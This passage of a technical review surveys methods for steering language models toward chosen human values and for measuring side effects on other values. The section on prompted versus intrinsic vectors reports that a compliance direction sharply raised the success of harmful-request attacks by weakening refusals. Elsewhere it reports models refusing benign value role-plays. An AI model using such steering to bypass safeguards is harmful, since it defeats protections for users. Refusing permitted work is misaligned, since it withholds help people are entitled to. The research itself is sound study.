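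The models and the amount of tuning also differ between papers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA's probe threshold ranges from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security, and its gate threshold from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. Han and colleagues use one steering strength for all ten values on their main model and tune only the layer. A success rate obtained with settings tuned for each value doesn't measure the same thing as one obtained at a common setting.

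### Counting gains and losses

Abbo and Belpaeme developed a score for prompts that records whether the value was there to begin with. They take a dialogue, use a classifier to detect whether its last two turns express the value, have the model write the next turn, and run the classifier again on the last turn plus the new text. Each dialogue then falls into one of four groups. The value may be gained (G), retained (R), lost (L) or absent both times (N), and the raw score is

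S = G + R − L − 0.5N

The penalty for an absence is half the penalty for a loss because some values don't apply to a short exchange. The last step rescales S so that 0 is the worst possible result for that set of dialogues and 1 is the best.

The case study used 1,000 dialogues and one model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Wizard-Vicuna without safety training. The baseline prompt asked for a short response, and the test prompt asked for a short one that "aligns with the value", followed by the value's name. For security, the baseline produced 279 gains, 250 retentions, 71 losses and 400 absences, so S = 279 + 250 − 71 − 200 = 258. Since 321 dialogues expressed security at the start and 679 didn't, the worst possible score was −321 − 339.5 = −660.5, and the rescaled score is (258 + 660.5)/(1,000 + 660.5) = 0.55. The test prompt raised the rescaled score for security to 0.88.

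The 279 gains under the baseline prompt occurred even though no one had asked for security, so a gain isn't necessarily an effect of steering. Only comparing the two prompts isolates that effect. The average score across the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

The table lists five of the values. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the rise as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

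| Value | Baseline prompt | Value named | Rise | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 76% |
| Achievement | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 84% |
| Security | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 74% |
| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 18% |

Universalism had the second-smallest rise of the ten values under the new prompt, although Abbo and Belpaeme name it among those that benefited most. It tied with achievement for the highest result because it started so high. Conformity rose by almost the same amount but had much more room to improve. This score requires reporting the baseline alongside the result, which makes such differences in starting point visible.

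The weak point is the classifier, which labels each reply as aligned with the value, neutral or opposed to it. On a standard test set it was right 51% of the time for security and 52% for self-direction, so the largest rise in the table is for a value the classifier often misclassifies. The score also counts opposed replies the same as neutral ones, and it doesn't measure changes in the other nine values. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge these limits.

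### Value words that failed to steer

The success of a prompt that only names a value is interesting, because a study from the year before had found that value words didn't steer models as expected. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, gave models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o the 21-item PVQ with two options per item, "This person is like me" and "This person is not like me". They added a sentence such as "Answer according to the value of self-direction" and measured

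effect(v) = p(c given v) − p(c given no value)

where p is a probability and c is the answer the model prefers when the prompt names the value v. They then ranked the effect of the value each item is about against the effects of the others. A rank of 11 meant that the relevant value had the largest effect and 0 that it had the smallest.

The ranks should have clustered near 11 if the models were steerable, but unrelated values often had more influence than the relevant one. Llama 3 and GPT-4o did slightly better in Chinese and German than in English, but no model did much better than chance.

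This test was much harder than CSR in one respect, because the right value had to rank above all the wrong ones. It could also give a low rank to a model that encoded the values correctly. Suppose an item describes someone creative, and without a value word the model answers "like me" with a probability of 0.90. Naming self-direction raises that to 0.97, an effect of 0.07. Naming conformity raises the probability of "not like me" from 0.10 to 0.70, an effect of 0.60. Both changes are in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts, but conformity counts as far more influential even though the item is about self-direction. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to explain the result. Moore and colleagues say that models may encode values in a way their test didn't capture.

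The intervention was also minimal, naming the value in a single word without defining it, and the model had to rate how similar it was to a stranger. ConVA instead changes the model's hidden states and has it give advice on a dilemma. Abbo and Belpaeme also use only the value's name, but they ask the model to write something that fits the value, which is closer to an ordinary writing task. Fuller prompts had already moved GPT-3.5's PVQ answers a long way in Kovač and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

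The 2024 result is therefore best read as a finding about bare value words and the models of that time, but the comparison behind it is still worth making. A study that reports only the security vector's CSR on security questions doesn't show what the tradition vector would have scored on the same questions. If the tradition vector scored nearly as high, the security vector's effect would be much less specific than its name suggests.

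### Two partly separate routes to the same value

A model can express the value of security because its training made it cautious or because it was prompted to. Han and colleagues call these intrinsic and prompted expression, and they tested whether the two rely on the same internal mechanisms.

Each model answered 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations, once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that assigned it a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Within each condition, the steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. Each value therefore had an intrinsic vector, from the answers given with an empty prompt, and a prompted vector, from the answers given with the value prompt.

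The two vectors for a value pointed in partly similar directions in every layer. To study what was specific to each, Han and colleagues removed the overlap. For the intrinsic vector a and the prompted vector p, the part of a that p doesn't share is

a − ((a·p) / (p·p)) p

and swapping a and p gives the part found only in the prompted vector. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four. The table shows the average change over the ten values in English, first in PVQ ratings and then in free-text answers to PVQ questions, which GPT-4o scored.

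| Vector | PVQ ratings (6-point scale) | Free-text answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Intrinsic part only | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted part only | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Removing what the two vectors share left the prompted vector with more than half its effect on the ratings and the intrinsic vector with almost none, so the two routes are not identical. In free text, the remainders were about equally strong and the full vectors had almost equal effects, so much of the prompted vector's advantage appears when the model has to pick a rating. The advantage also depends on the model and the steering strength. With Llama 3.1 8B, it held at a strength of 2, but at a strength of 4 the intrinsic vector raised English ratings by 1.54 and the prompted one by 1.02.

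The two vectors also produced different writing. When Han and colleagues steered towards achievement, frequent words included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted vector. A judge that responds to keywords would therefore favour the prompted vector, which is a reason to instruct judges to look past keywords, as Han and colleagues did.

The part that prompting adds was similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues suspected that it was a general tendency to comply with instructions. They tested this with harmful requests, accompanied by system prompts urging the model to help. Adding the average difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors raised the success rate of these attacks on one benchmark from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the same direction also improved compliance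 with instructions about grammatical gender in translation, a task unrelated to Schwartz's values.

A vector learned from prompted answers may therefore score higher partly because it makes the model more obedient, and it could also weaken refusals. Neither effect helps someone who wants advice that puts security first. Han and colleagues class ConVA as an intrinsic method because its texts contain no instruction to hold a value. Jin and colleagues saw a small improvement when they added a favourable prompt to ConVA. This would be expected if prompting works partly through a separate mechanism, but it could have other causes.

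## Whether a value can be set to a chosen degree

A success rate doesn't show whether a model can favour security slightly or strongly on request. To test this, researchers have to request several levels of the same value and measure how strongly each resulting text supports or rejects it.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, plots the measured intensity of a value against the requested level. The dose can be a phrase in a prompt, a number or a steering strength. The table shows invented results for three models that fail in different ways when asked for four levels of the value "security" on a scale from −10 to +10.

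| Requested intensity | −8.5 | −5 | +5 | +8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | −5 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Compression | −3.4 | −2 | +2 | +3.4 |
| Asymmetry | +1 | +3 | +5 | +8.5 |

With saturation, larger requests have no further effect past a certain point. With compression, different requests produce different levels, but the levels are too close together (here, each is 40% of the requested distance from zero). With asymmetry, raising a value works better or worse than lowering it. For example, the model in the last row supports security exactly as much as requested but never opposes it.

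A test that included only requests for support would not reveal the asymmetric model's fault. The compressed model would get a perfect score on a rank correlation, but Chang and colleagues' miscalibration measure would show the shortfall. An experimenter who knows the curve can correct for mild compression by asking for more than they want, but once the curve goes flat, stronger requests have no further effect.

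The average score can match the requested value even when no individual answer does. For example, if half the answers to a request for +5 score +10 and the other half score 0, the average is +5. The curves in the studies below are averages over many answers, so they can hide this problem.

### Measuring intensity by ranking

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested whether a value can be set to a chosen degree, across 32 values and ten models. They first needed a way to measure a value's intensity. The common method is to ask a judge model for a number, but different models give very different numbers. In their conference slides, five models' ratings of how far stealing bread for a starving father supports benevolence range from −10 to +10.

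To see how general the problem was, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value and compared direct ratings with scores they derived from rankings.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some models scored as support and others as opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
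| Pairs of texts in the same order as in human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking helps because models use the scale differently but often agree on the order. One model might rate three texts −2, 4 and 9, and another −9, −3 and 1. They disagree by at least seven points on every text but put them in the same order. Ranking doesn't remove the disagreement, though, since the models still differed on the sign for 29% of the texts.

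The method needs reference texts with known scores, so Kim and colleagues built a database of 10,000 texts per value. Five language models compared the texts two at a time and chose the one that supported the value more. Each text took part in about 60 comparisons on average. A statistical model then gave every text a score θ that best explained the choices, assuming that

P(i ranks above j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

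The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −10 to +10. Seven models checked for implausible scores, and people reviewed any text that at least two models flagged.

To score a new answer, the system draws five of these texts as anchors, one from each of five bands of the scale. A judge model, Gemma 3, ranks the answer and the anchors from most supportive to most opposing. The system does this three times with different anchors. The probability of a whole ranking is a product of terms like the one above:

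P(ranking) = Π e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + … + e^θₖ)

Here θⱼ is the score of the text in place j, k is the last place (sixth), and each denominator includes the text in place j and every text ranked below it. The anchors keep their database scores, and the answer gets the score that makes the three rankings most probable. For example, suppose the anchors score −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 in all three rankings. If the answer is always ranked between the anchors at 4 and 8, its score is about 6. If one of the three rankings instead places it between the anchors at 0 and 4, its score is about 4.6.

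An answer that ranks above every anchor gets the score of the highest anchor it was compared with, which may be 7 or 8 instead of 10. Some saturation at the top of a curve may therefore come from the measurement rather than the model.

The database also scores each value on a separate scale, so a 6 for security and a 6 for achievement don't mean that an answer gives them equal weight. The method can show whether security rose between two answers, but not whether security outranks achievement, which is what a value profile describes.

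### Requesting four degrees

Kim and colleagues asked for each value at four levels. Their main prompt extends the Value Anchor prompt from Rozen and colleagues. It tells the model to act as a person who "strongly values" (+2), "slightly values" (+1), "slightly rejects" (−1) or "strongly rejects" (−2) something, and then gives the value's definition. The model answers a question in at most 100 words.

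An alternative prompt replaces the label with three short texts that a user supposedly wrote or agreed with, and the model has to infer the user's values from them. The texts come from the matching part of the database: −10 to −7 for the target −2, −7 to −3 for −1, 3 to 7 for +1, and 7 to 10 for +2.

Neither prompt calls for a neutral stance, and the word "slightly" doesn't set a target score between 3 and 7. The main results are steering gains (the steered score minus the default score), which measure how far an answer moved but not how close it came to a requested number.

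Twelve of the 32 values come from Schwartz's theory. They are the ten basic values plus humility and face, which the refined version adds. The rest are six moral foundations, such as loyalty, seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as gratitude, and seven categories of human rights. The models answered 500 questions from five existing collections, and Kim and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by how they responded.

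| Steerability | Models | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet | Small shifts, especially downwards |
| Moderate | Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Mistral 3.1 | Clear upward shifts, moderate downward ones |
| Strong | Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4 | The largest shifts in both directions |

The alternative prompt produced the same order of models but compressed the curve by reducing the largest shifts.

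Models can respond differently even when a value is set to the same degree. In one question, the model chooses between giving a large sum to charity and keeping it for a luxury it has been saving for. When told to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, Grok-4 and Gemini kept the money, Phi-4 suggested dividing it, and Claude declined to play the role. Qwen3 donated the money, on the confused reasoning that its character wanted to act against other people's interests.

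Claude and Phi-4 are both hard to steer, but apparently for different reasons. On benevolence and universalism, Claude's refusals exceeded other models' by more than 20%, while Phi-4 had one of the lowest refusal rates.

The grouping applies to models from 2024 and 2025. Gemma 3's place among the most steerable models should be treated with some caution because it is also the judge, and it may recognise degrees more easily in its own phrasing. Kim and colleagues chose it as the judge because its rankings were least affected by a text's position in the list. Replacing the judge changed the scores of unsteered answers only modestly, but that check didn't include steered answers.

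### Lowering a value is harder

Raising a value generally worked better than lowering it, though this varied by value. Benevolence and universalism were the hardest to lower, while values that were already high by default, such as security, had little room to rise.

A request to reject a value could still produce answers that supported it. On one set of questions, requests to reject conformity produced an average score of +4.7, compared with +7.1 for requests to support it. When the requests instead named conformity's two components (following rules and not upsetting others), the score fell to −1.7. The same technique made little difference for benevolence, whose score went from −3.3 to −3.7.

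Part of the asymmetry probably comes from safety training. Refusals became more common as the targets became more negative, peaking at −2. A refusal that defends caring for loved ones would also tend to rank as support for benevolence, which moves the measured score away from the target.

Models also moved away from the requested level during long conversations, which a test with a single question would not reveal. Kim and colleagues set benevolence to +2 or −2 at the start, then asked Gemma 3 and Qwen3 a series of 100 questions without repeating the instruction. The answers drifted towards neutral under both settings, slightly faster under the negative one.

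Numerical controls inside the model did not make it possible to set a value to a chosen degree. On Qwen3-32B, the researchers tried steering vectors at strengths from −10 to +10. Some values moved, but even the largest shifts were limited. This doesn't contradict ConVA's high success rates, which came from a different model and method and don't measure how strongly a value is expressed.

### How well the scores match human judgement

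Twenty-five people checked the scoring method, giving 2,000 numerical ratings and 1,500 judgements about order. The database scores differed from the people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

When people chose which of two texts better expressed a value, their choice matched the method's 85.3% of the time. The method's scores for the two texts differed by 6.44 points on average when the choices matched and by 2.80 points when they didn't. The midpoints of the database ranges for +1 and +2 are 5 and 8.5, only 3.5 points apart. The method is therefore probably much better at separating support from opposition than at separating slight support from strong support, which is the harder part of controlling degree.

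A finer test supports the same conclusion. People sorted texts into six levels of intensity, and the method matched the exact level in 60.8% of cases and was within one level in 86.7%.

### Several degrees in one request

Kim and colleagues also requested levels for several values at once. With two compatible values, the effects roughly added up, and a stronger request for one predictably shifted the answers towards it. Requests for opposed values interfered with each other. When the prompt told the model to strongly reject both, one often fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly.

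When the prompt set targets for five values, it assigned +2 to one, +1 to two, −1 to one and −2 to one. The researchers tried five arrangements of these targets. The value set to +2 dominated the result each time, and the negative targets mostly weakened support for a value without turning it into opposition. For example, when universalism was set to +2 and benevolence to −2, benevolence ended up closer to neutral. A value could also fall despite a positive target, as conformity did when universalism was set to +2.

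In one example, the prompt described someone who strongly values pleasure, slightly values achievement and power, slightly rejects independence, and strongly rejects novelty. The question was again whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. All six answers that Kim and colleagues print choose the luxury. Several mention success or control, but a prompt that asked only for pleasure would have led to the same choice.

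The job-seeker could have a similar problem. With security at +2, achievement at +1 and stimulation at −2, a model would probably recommend the agency and mention promotion briefly. It might leave out the excitement of the start-up, although a target of −2 means that excitement should still count, but much less than usual. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that exact control isn't always possible, especially with negative targets and combinations of values.

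### A numerical target with little effect

A model may not treat a number in a prompt as more exact than a word like "slightly". Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o play an IT professional with self-direction at 0.9 and hedonism between 0.2 and 0.6. The character has spent a long day debugging, eaten chips and a burger, and feels groggy. The options for the evening are the gym, a late meal, sleep, or a bar with friends.

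Over 100 trials, GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6. Raising hedonism from 0.2 to 0.5 barely changed the choice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model gives too much weight to the dominant value, since even very self-directed people often rest after such a day. But a flat curve isn't necessarily an error. Self-direction stays above hedonism at every setting, so someone who always acted on their strongest value would always go to the gym. The case study also has no human choices for comparison, and it isn't obvious that going to the gym expresses self-direction more than sleeping does. Zhang and colleagues call the study preliminary, but it does show that when a model chooses between a few options, its choice can stay the same despite large differences in the requested degree.

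The larger experiments compared simulated users with the real people whose reviews, posts and movements the models imitated. Prompts that made the model reason more about psychology produced simulated users who differed less in how strongly they held a value. At the two highest reasoning settings, the variance in value scores was 35% and 41% below that of the real users, and the average scores moved towards the extremes.

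Zhang and colleagues reduced this effect by fine-tuning a model on real behaviour and adding a separate verifier, which picks the candidate action that best fits the person's values. The variance was then within about 1% of the human variance. This suggests that the simulated population had a realistic spread, but it doesn't show whether each simulated person had the right level.

### Training towards a level

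Training could improve control over how strongly a model expresses a value if it rewarded the model for reaching the requested level. *VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model that answers the question unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its answers. A detector estimates how strongly the original answer expresses each of the ten basic values. Another component translates an instruction such as "more conservation-oriented" into changes in those scores. The target is the original scores plus these changes, with each score kept between −1 and +1.

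The training data consist of 45,442 rewritten answers, whose values a language model labelled on a five-point scale. Training uses one reward for matching the target profile and another for preserving the facts in the original answer. The second reward is meant to keep the rewriter from, for example, inventing a better pension when the job-seeker wants more emphasis on security.

The reward for values is based on cosine similarity:

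cos(p, t) = p·t / (‖p‖ ‖t‖)

where p is the profile of the rewritten answer and t is the target. This compares the directions of the two profiles but not their lengths. If the target is +1 for security and +0.5 for achievement, with everything else at 0, a rewrite at +0.2 and +0.1 earns the full reward. Chen and colleagues chose this measure to capture the relative profile, but it means that the training doesn't reward the right level.

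The table compares the trained rewriter with several prompted models. Distance is the straight-line distance between the target and the result, so lower is better.

| Rewriter | Consistency with original facts | Distance to target | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.234 | 0.908 | 0.674 |
| VISA (Qwen3-4B after training) | 0.873 | 0.776 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.709 |
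| GPT-4o, reasoning prompt | 0.651 | 0.757 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple prompt | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.746 |

VISA preserved the facts best, but it came no closer to the target than GPT-4o did with a simple prompt. Its main achievement is making a small model about as accurate on values as a much larger one while changing less of the content. If the five points are evenly spaced between −1 and +1, a distance of 0.776 is roughly equivalent to missing two or three of the ten values by one step each.

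*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (2025) treats control as reaching a target level instead of maximising a score. A small added network predicts from the text written so far how intense the finished answer will be, and the method adjusts the model's hidden states to bring that prediction closer to the requested level. If the requested level is 3, the method adjusts downward when the prediction is 4 and upward when it is 2. Under a method that only pushes a value up, 4 would count as the better result. The approach is designed for text attributes in general, and applying it to values would require a reliable intensity score to train on, which direct ratings don't seem to provide.

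### Doses that change priorities

*Constitutional Value Potentials* measures the response to steering as a priority margin between two values, such as privacy and autonomy. A judge model scores how well an answer preserves each value, from 0 to 100, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. Scores of 80 for privacy and 60 for autonomy give a margin of +20. Unlike Kim and colleagues' scores, this puts both values on one scale, but the margin doesn't show how well the answer preserves either value, since scores of 30 and 10 would also give +20.

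The intervention fixes a hidden state at a chosen position along a steering direction:

h' = h + (α − u·h)u

Here h is the original hidden state, u is a direction of length 1 that separates answers favouring one value from answers favouring the other, and α is the chosen position. If α is 5, the intervention adds 3 to a state at 2 along that direction and subtracts 1 from a state at 6. Adding the same vector to both states would move them by the same amount and leave them in different places.

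In Qwen2.5-7B, the average margin across ten pairs of values rose with positive doses and fell with negative ones. On eight of the pairs, going from a negative dose to a positive one of the same size changed the margin by an average of 59.0 points, on a scale from −100 to +100. Random directions changed it by an average of 3.2 points, although some had large effects.

Stronger doses also made the answers less coherent, as measured by fluency, relevance and self-consistency. The trend remained when the researchers kept only answers with a coherence score of at least 85 out of 100. But that filter removes the answers that the steering damaged most, so this result doesn't show that strong doses are usable.

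The evidence for the shape of the curve is also fairly thin. Each point for a given pair rests on 35 to 40 judgements, the averages have no uncertainty intervals, and the test requests overlap with those the researchers used to choose the settings. The effect also varied in strength between pairs and was small for honesty against wellbeing. To get a margin of exactly +20 for a particular pair, someone would have to measure the curve for that pair, find the dose that produces +20 on average, and check that the answers at that dose still make sense.

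## Measuring changes in values that were not targeted

A model may reach the requested level of security and still give the job-seeker poor advice, because the same intervention also changed how much weight it gives to tradition or benevolence. Spillover is any change, up or down, in a value that nobody targeted. Leakage is the part of spillover that consists of unintended increases. If steering towards security raises tradition by 10 points and lowers stimulation by 30, both changes are spillover, but only the rise in tradition is leakage. (*Value Leakage* (2026) uses the term differently, for cases where a model's own values influence an answer against the user's wishes.)

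### Leakage mass and leakage ratios

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, proposed a set of leakage scores along with NeVA, a steering method meant to reduce leakage. The scores build on the control success rate (CSR). Each of the ten basic values has its own 100 test questions, so an experimenter can steer towards one value and ask the questions written for another. For a target value i and a different value j, the change is

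ΔS(i→j) = CSR of j when i is the target − CSR of j without steering

Unlike centred scores, these rates don't have to add up to zero, so all ten could rise at once. The leakage mass keeps only the increases:

Leak(j, i) = max(ΔS(i→j), 0)

The normalised leakage ratio (NLR) compares this accidental rise in j with the rise the same method achieves when j is the target:

NLR(j, i) = Leak(j, i) / Gain(j)

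Gain(j) is the CSR of j when j is the target, minus its CSR without steering. If that difference is zero or negative, a small positive constant replaces it.

Suppose value j scores 10% at baseline, 50% when it is the target and 30% when value i is the target. The leakage mass is 20 percentage points and the gain is 40, so the ratio is 20/40 = 0.5, which means that steering towards i raised j half as much as steering towards j did.

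The paper's printed formula divides by Gain(i), the gain of the value being steered, instead. The subscript is probably a mistake, because the paper's text describes the gain of the evaluated value j and the equation just before defines Gain(j). The subscript does affect the result. If value i rose from 20% to 100% when targeted, the printed formula would give 20/80 = 0.25. This is the unintended rise in j per point of intended rise in i, which is a different measure but would also be useful to know.

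With either denominator, the ratio ignores decreases. If a value opposed to the target falls from 60% to 20%, ΔS is −40 points and the leakage mass is zero. A method that lowered all nine other values by 40 points would have a perfect leakage score. The job-seeker would get advice from a model that showed much less concern for other people, and the score would not reflect the change.

Dividing the accidental change in a value by the change a method produces when targeting that value can also exaggerate side effects if the targeted change is small. If a method can raise power by only 2 points when power is the target, an accidental rise of 4 points gives a ratio of 2, although 4 points is only four answers out of 100.

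A fourth score, the normalised group leakage ratio, measures what share of the leakage into one higher-order group of values comes from steering towards each group. It sums the leakage masses that the receiving group's values get when each group's values are the targets, then divides each sum by the receiving group's total. If the conservation values receive 30 points of leakage from steering towards other conservation values and 10 from steering towards values in other groups, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Yang and colleagues consider leakage within a group more controllable than leakage between groups.

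Because the shares always add up to 1, they don't show how much leakage there was. Leakage of 3 points and 1 point would give the same shares, 0.75 and 0.25. Group size also affects the shares. If leakage were spread evenly over all pairs of values, 22% of the leakage into conservation, which has three values, would come from within the group, compared with 11% for self-transcendence, which has two.

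### How NeVA edits selected neurons

Yang and colleagues argue that ConVA also affects values it does not target, because it shifts the whole hidden state and the representations of different values overlap. NeVA instead changes a small share of the model's neurons.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward part, whose output is a sum over neurons:

F = Σ mₖnₖ

Here nₖ is a fixed list of numbers that neuron k can add to the hidden state, and mₖ is its activation, which depends on the text. NeVA first trains linear probes on ConVA's matched texts and keeps the layers where a probe classifies more than 95% of new texts correctly. It then calculates the cosine similarity s between each nₖ and the probe's direction, and selects the neurons whose nₖ points most strongly towards the value or away from it. For most values, it selects 3% of the neurons in the chosen layers.

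While the model generates text, NeVA changes the activation of each selected neuron to

m' = m · (1 + sign(m) · sign(s) · β)

where β is the editing strength and sign(·) is +1 or −1. Take β = 0.9 and an activation of 2. If the neuron points towards security, its activation rises to 3.8, and if it points away, it falls to 0.2. Negative activations work the other way round, because subtracting a direction that points away from security pushes the state towards it. The edit thus nearly doubles every selected contribution in favour of security and removes 90% of every contribution against it. An inactive neuron stays inactive, since multiplying zero by anything leaves zero.

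Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the model close to its baseline, so the choice of neurons matters. But the selection step uses only the target value's probe and doesn't exclude neurons that also affect other values, so any reduction in leakage must come from editing few neurons.

The table shows the results for achievement on LLaMA-3-8B, the main test model, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

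| Method | Neurons edited | Strength β | CSR | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 6% | 100% |
| ConVA | – | – | 28% | 100% |
| NeVA | 1% | 0.9 | 33% | 100% |
| NeVA, chosen setting | 3% | 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
| NeVA | 5% | 0.9 | 64% | 93% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.6 | 36% | 100% |

NeVA had the highest success rate on all ten values. Its average score on MMLU, a test of general ability, was 64.1%, the same as ConVA's and slightly below the unmodified model's 65.7%.

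### How much NeVA reduced leakage

Over the 90 pairs of different values, the normalised leakage ratio averaged 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, a reduction of about 40%. With ConVA, many pairs had a ratio of 1 or more, including some pairs of non-adjacent values. NeVA's leakage was more concentrated within higher-order groups than ConVA's.

These averages divide leakage by the target gain, which is larger with NeVA, so they don't show that NeVA caused 40% less leakage in percentage points. For achievement, the gain is 22 points with ConVA and 46 with NeVA, so the same 11 points of leakage would give a ratio of 0.50 for ConVA and 0.24 for NeVA. Yang and colleagues say they compared the methods at comparable target strength, which is hard to reconcile with NeVA's higher success rates. A fairer test would weaken NeVA until its success rates matched ConVA's (editing 1% of neurons comes close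 for achievement) and then compare the leakage masses.

Yang and colleagues also removed ConVA's gate so that the method would steer on every question. With the gate, a security vector would often stay off during a question about hedonism, so ConVA's leakage would probably be lower.

Some of the measured leakage may not be a change in values. The test questions printed in the paper all ask whether someone should take the option that serves the value, such as "Should Hannah choose to work towards becoming a partner at her firm". The judge has to label an answer "No" if it sets out to weigh pros and cons. An intervention that only made the model more willing to say yes would therefore raise the CSR for every value, and the formula would count this as leakage. Asking each question again with the options reversed would separate this effect from a change in values. The printed judge prompt for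 achievement also ends by asking about "a strong preference for security", apparently left over from another value's prompt. This could blur the distinction between the two values, which a leakage score depends on.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neuron editing can't fully isolate adjacent or competing values, and they think some leakage within a group results from how values are related. They designed NeVA for one target at a time and warn that adding together edits for several values may be unstable. They tested it with single questions, so their results don't show whether leakage grows over a long conversation.

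### The Value Alignment Tax

Leakage ratios compare averages. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) also measures whether the changes in different values rise and fall together across cases.

Chen and Shen used a language model to write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene, it also wrote actions that express or go against each of 56 narrower values, such as wealth (part of power) and politeness (part of conformity), for a total of 29,568 actions. The tested model rated each action on a five-point scale, and Chen and Shen converted the rating to a score between −1 and +1, reversing the sign when the action went against the value. They averaged the scores for the narrower values to get a score for each basic value. They repeated this after steering and calculated the shift in each value for every test case.

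The gain-normalised deviation is a simpler measure than the leakage mass. It divides the average shift in another value by the size of the target's gain. If the target is security, and security rises by 0.20 while benevolence falls by 0.05, the deviation for benevolence is −0.25. Unlike the leakage mass, this measure keeps the sign of the shift, so it includes decreases.

The tax itself starts from correlations. For two values u and w, let ρ(u, w) be Spearman's correlation between their shifts across the test cases. Then

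VAT(u) = √(Σ ρ(u, w)²)

nVAT = √(Σ VAT(u)² / 10)

The first sum runs over the values paired with u, and the second over all ten values. If the shifts in security correlate at 0.3 with those in conformity, at −0.4 with those in stimulation and at 0 with the rest, VAT(security) is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Squaring removes the signs, so a negative correlation counts as much as a positive one of the same size. A third number, the Gini coefficient, measures how unevenly the coupling is spread over the ten values, from 0 (evenly spread) towards 1 (concentrated in a few).

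An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose a prompt that targets security produces these shifts in four cases:

| Value | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.25 |
| Tradition | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Universalism | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Tradition's average change is zero, so a leakage ratio based on these averages would also be zero, as would the gain-normalised deviation. But its shifts have exactly the same order as those in security, and the correlation is 1. The job-seeker would see more talk of family custom in exactly the answers where the steering worked best. However, the correlation does not detect the change in universalism, which rises by the same amount every time and so has no variation to correlate. Its average change is almost as large as the target's. Measuring spillover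 therefore requires both the signed average shifts and the correlations.

### What the tax looked like in four models

Chen and Shen steered DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B with prompts containing two, four or eight example decisions. The main targets were higher security and lower power, hedonism and stimulation. The gains ranged from −0.18, a move in the wrong direction, to 0.83. The normalised tax (nVAT) stayed between 0.09 and 0.15.

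Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with quite different taxes. For instance, steering towards security with two examples produced a gain of 0.08 and a tax of 0.11 in DeepSeek, but a gain of 0.07 and a tax of 0.15 in GPT-4o-mini. The difference in tax is larger than the standard deviations they report (0.01 and 0.02), which they calculated by repeatedly resampling the scenes.

It is less clear that the tax measures a side effect of steering. Hedonism in Gemini had the largest gain, 0.83, with a tax of 0.13. In GPT-4o-mini, hedonism moved by only 0.02, but the tax was 0.14. If steering caused the tax, the tax should be much smaller when the target barely moves.

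Part of this tax may be due to chance. Squared correlations can't cancel out, so even values that shift independently will have a tax above zero in a finite sample. Resampling shows that the tax is stable, but not how much of it would remain if the values were unrelated. Shuffling each value's shifts across the test cases and recalculating the tax would give an estimate of that amount.

The correlations also seem to be weak. The reported figures imply that the formula leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself, because including those ten entries would make the nVAT at least 1. An nVAT of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values. The Gini coefficients, from 0.07 to 0.16, suggest that the coupling was fairly evenly spread, although conformity, tradition and security often had the highest individual taxes.

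Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The table gives averages over versions of the model saved during training.

| Target | Gain, supervised | Gain, DPO | nVAT, supervised | nVAT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Lower stimulation | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
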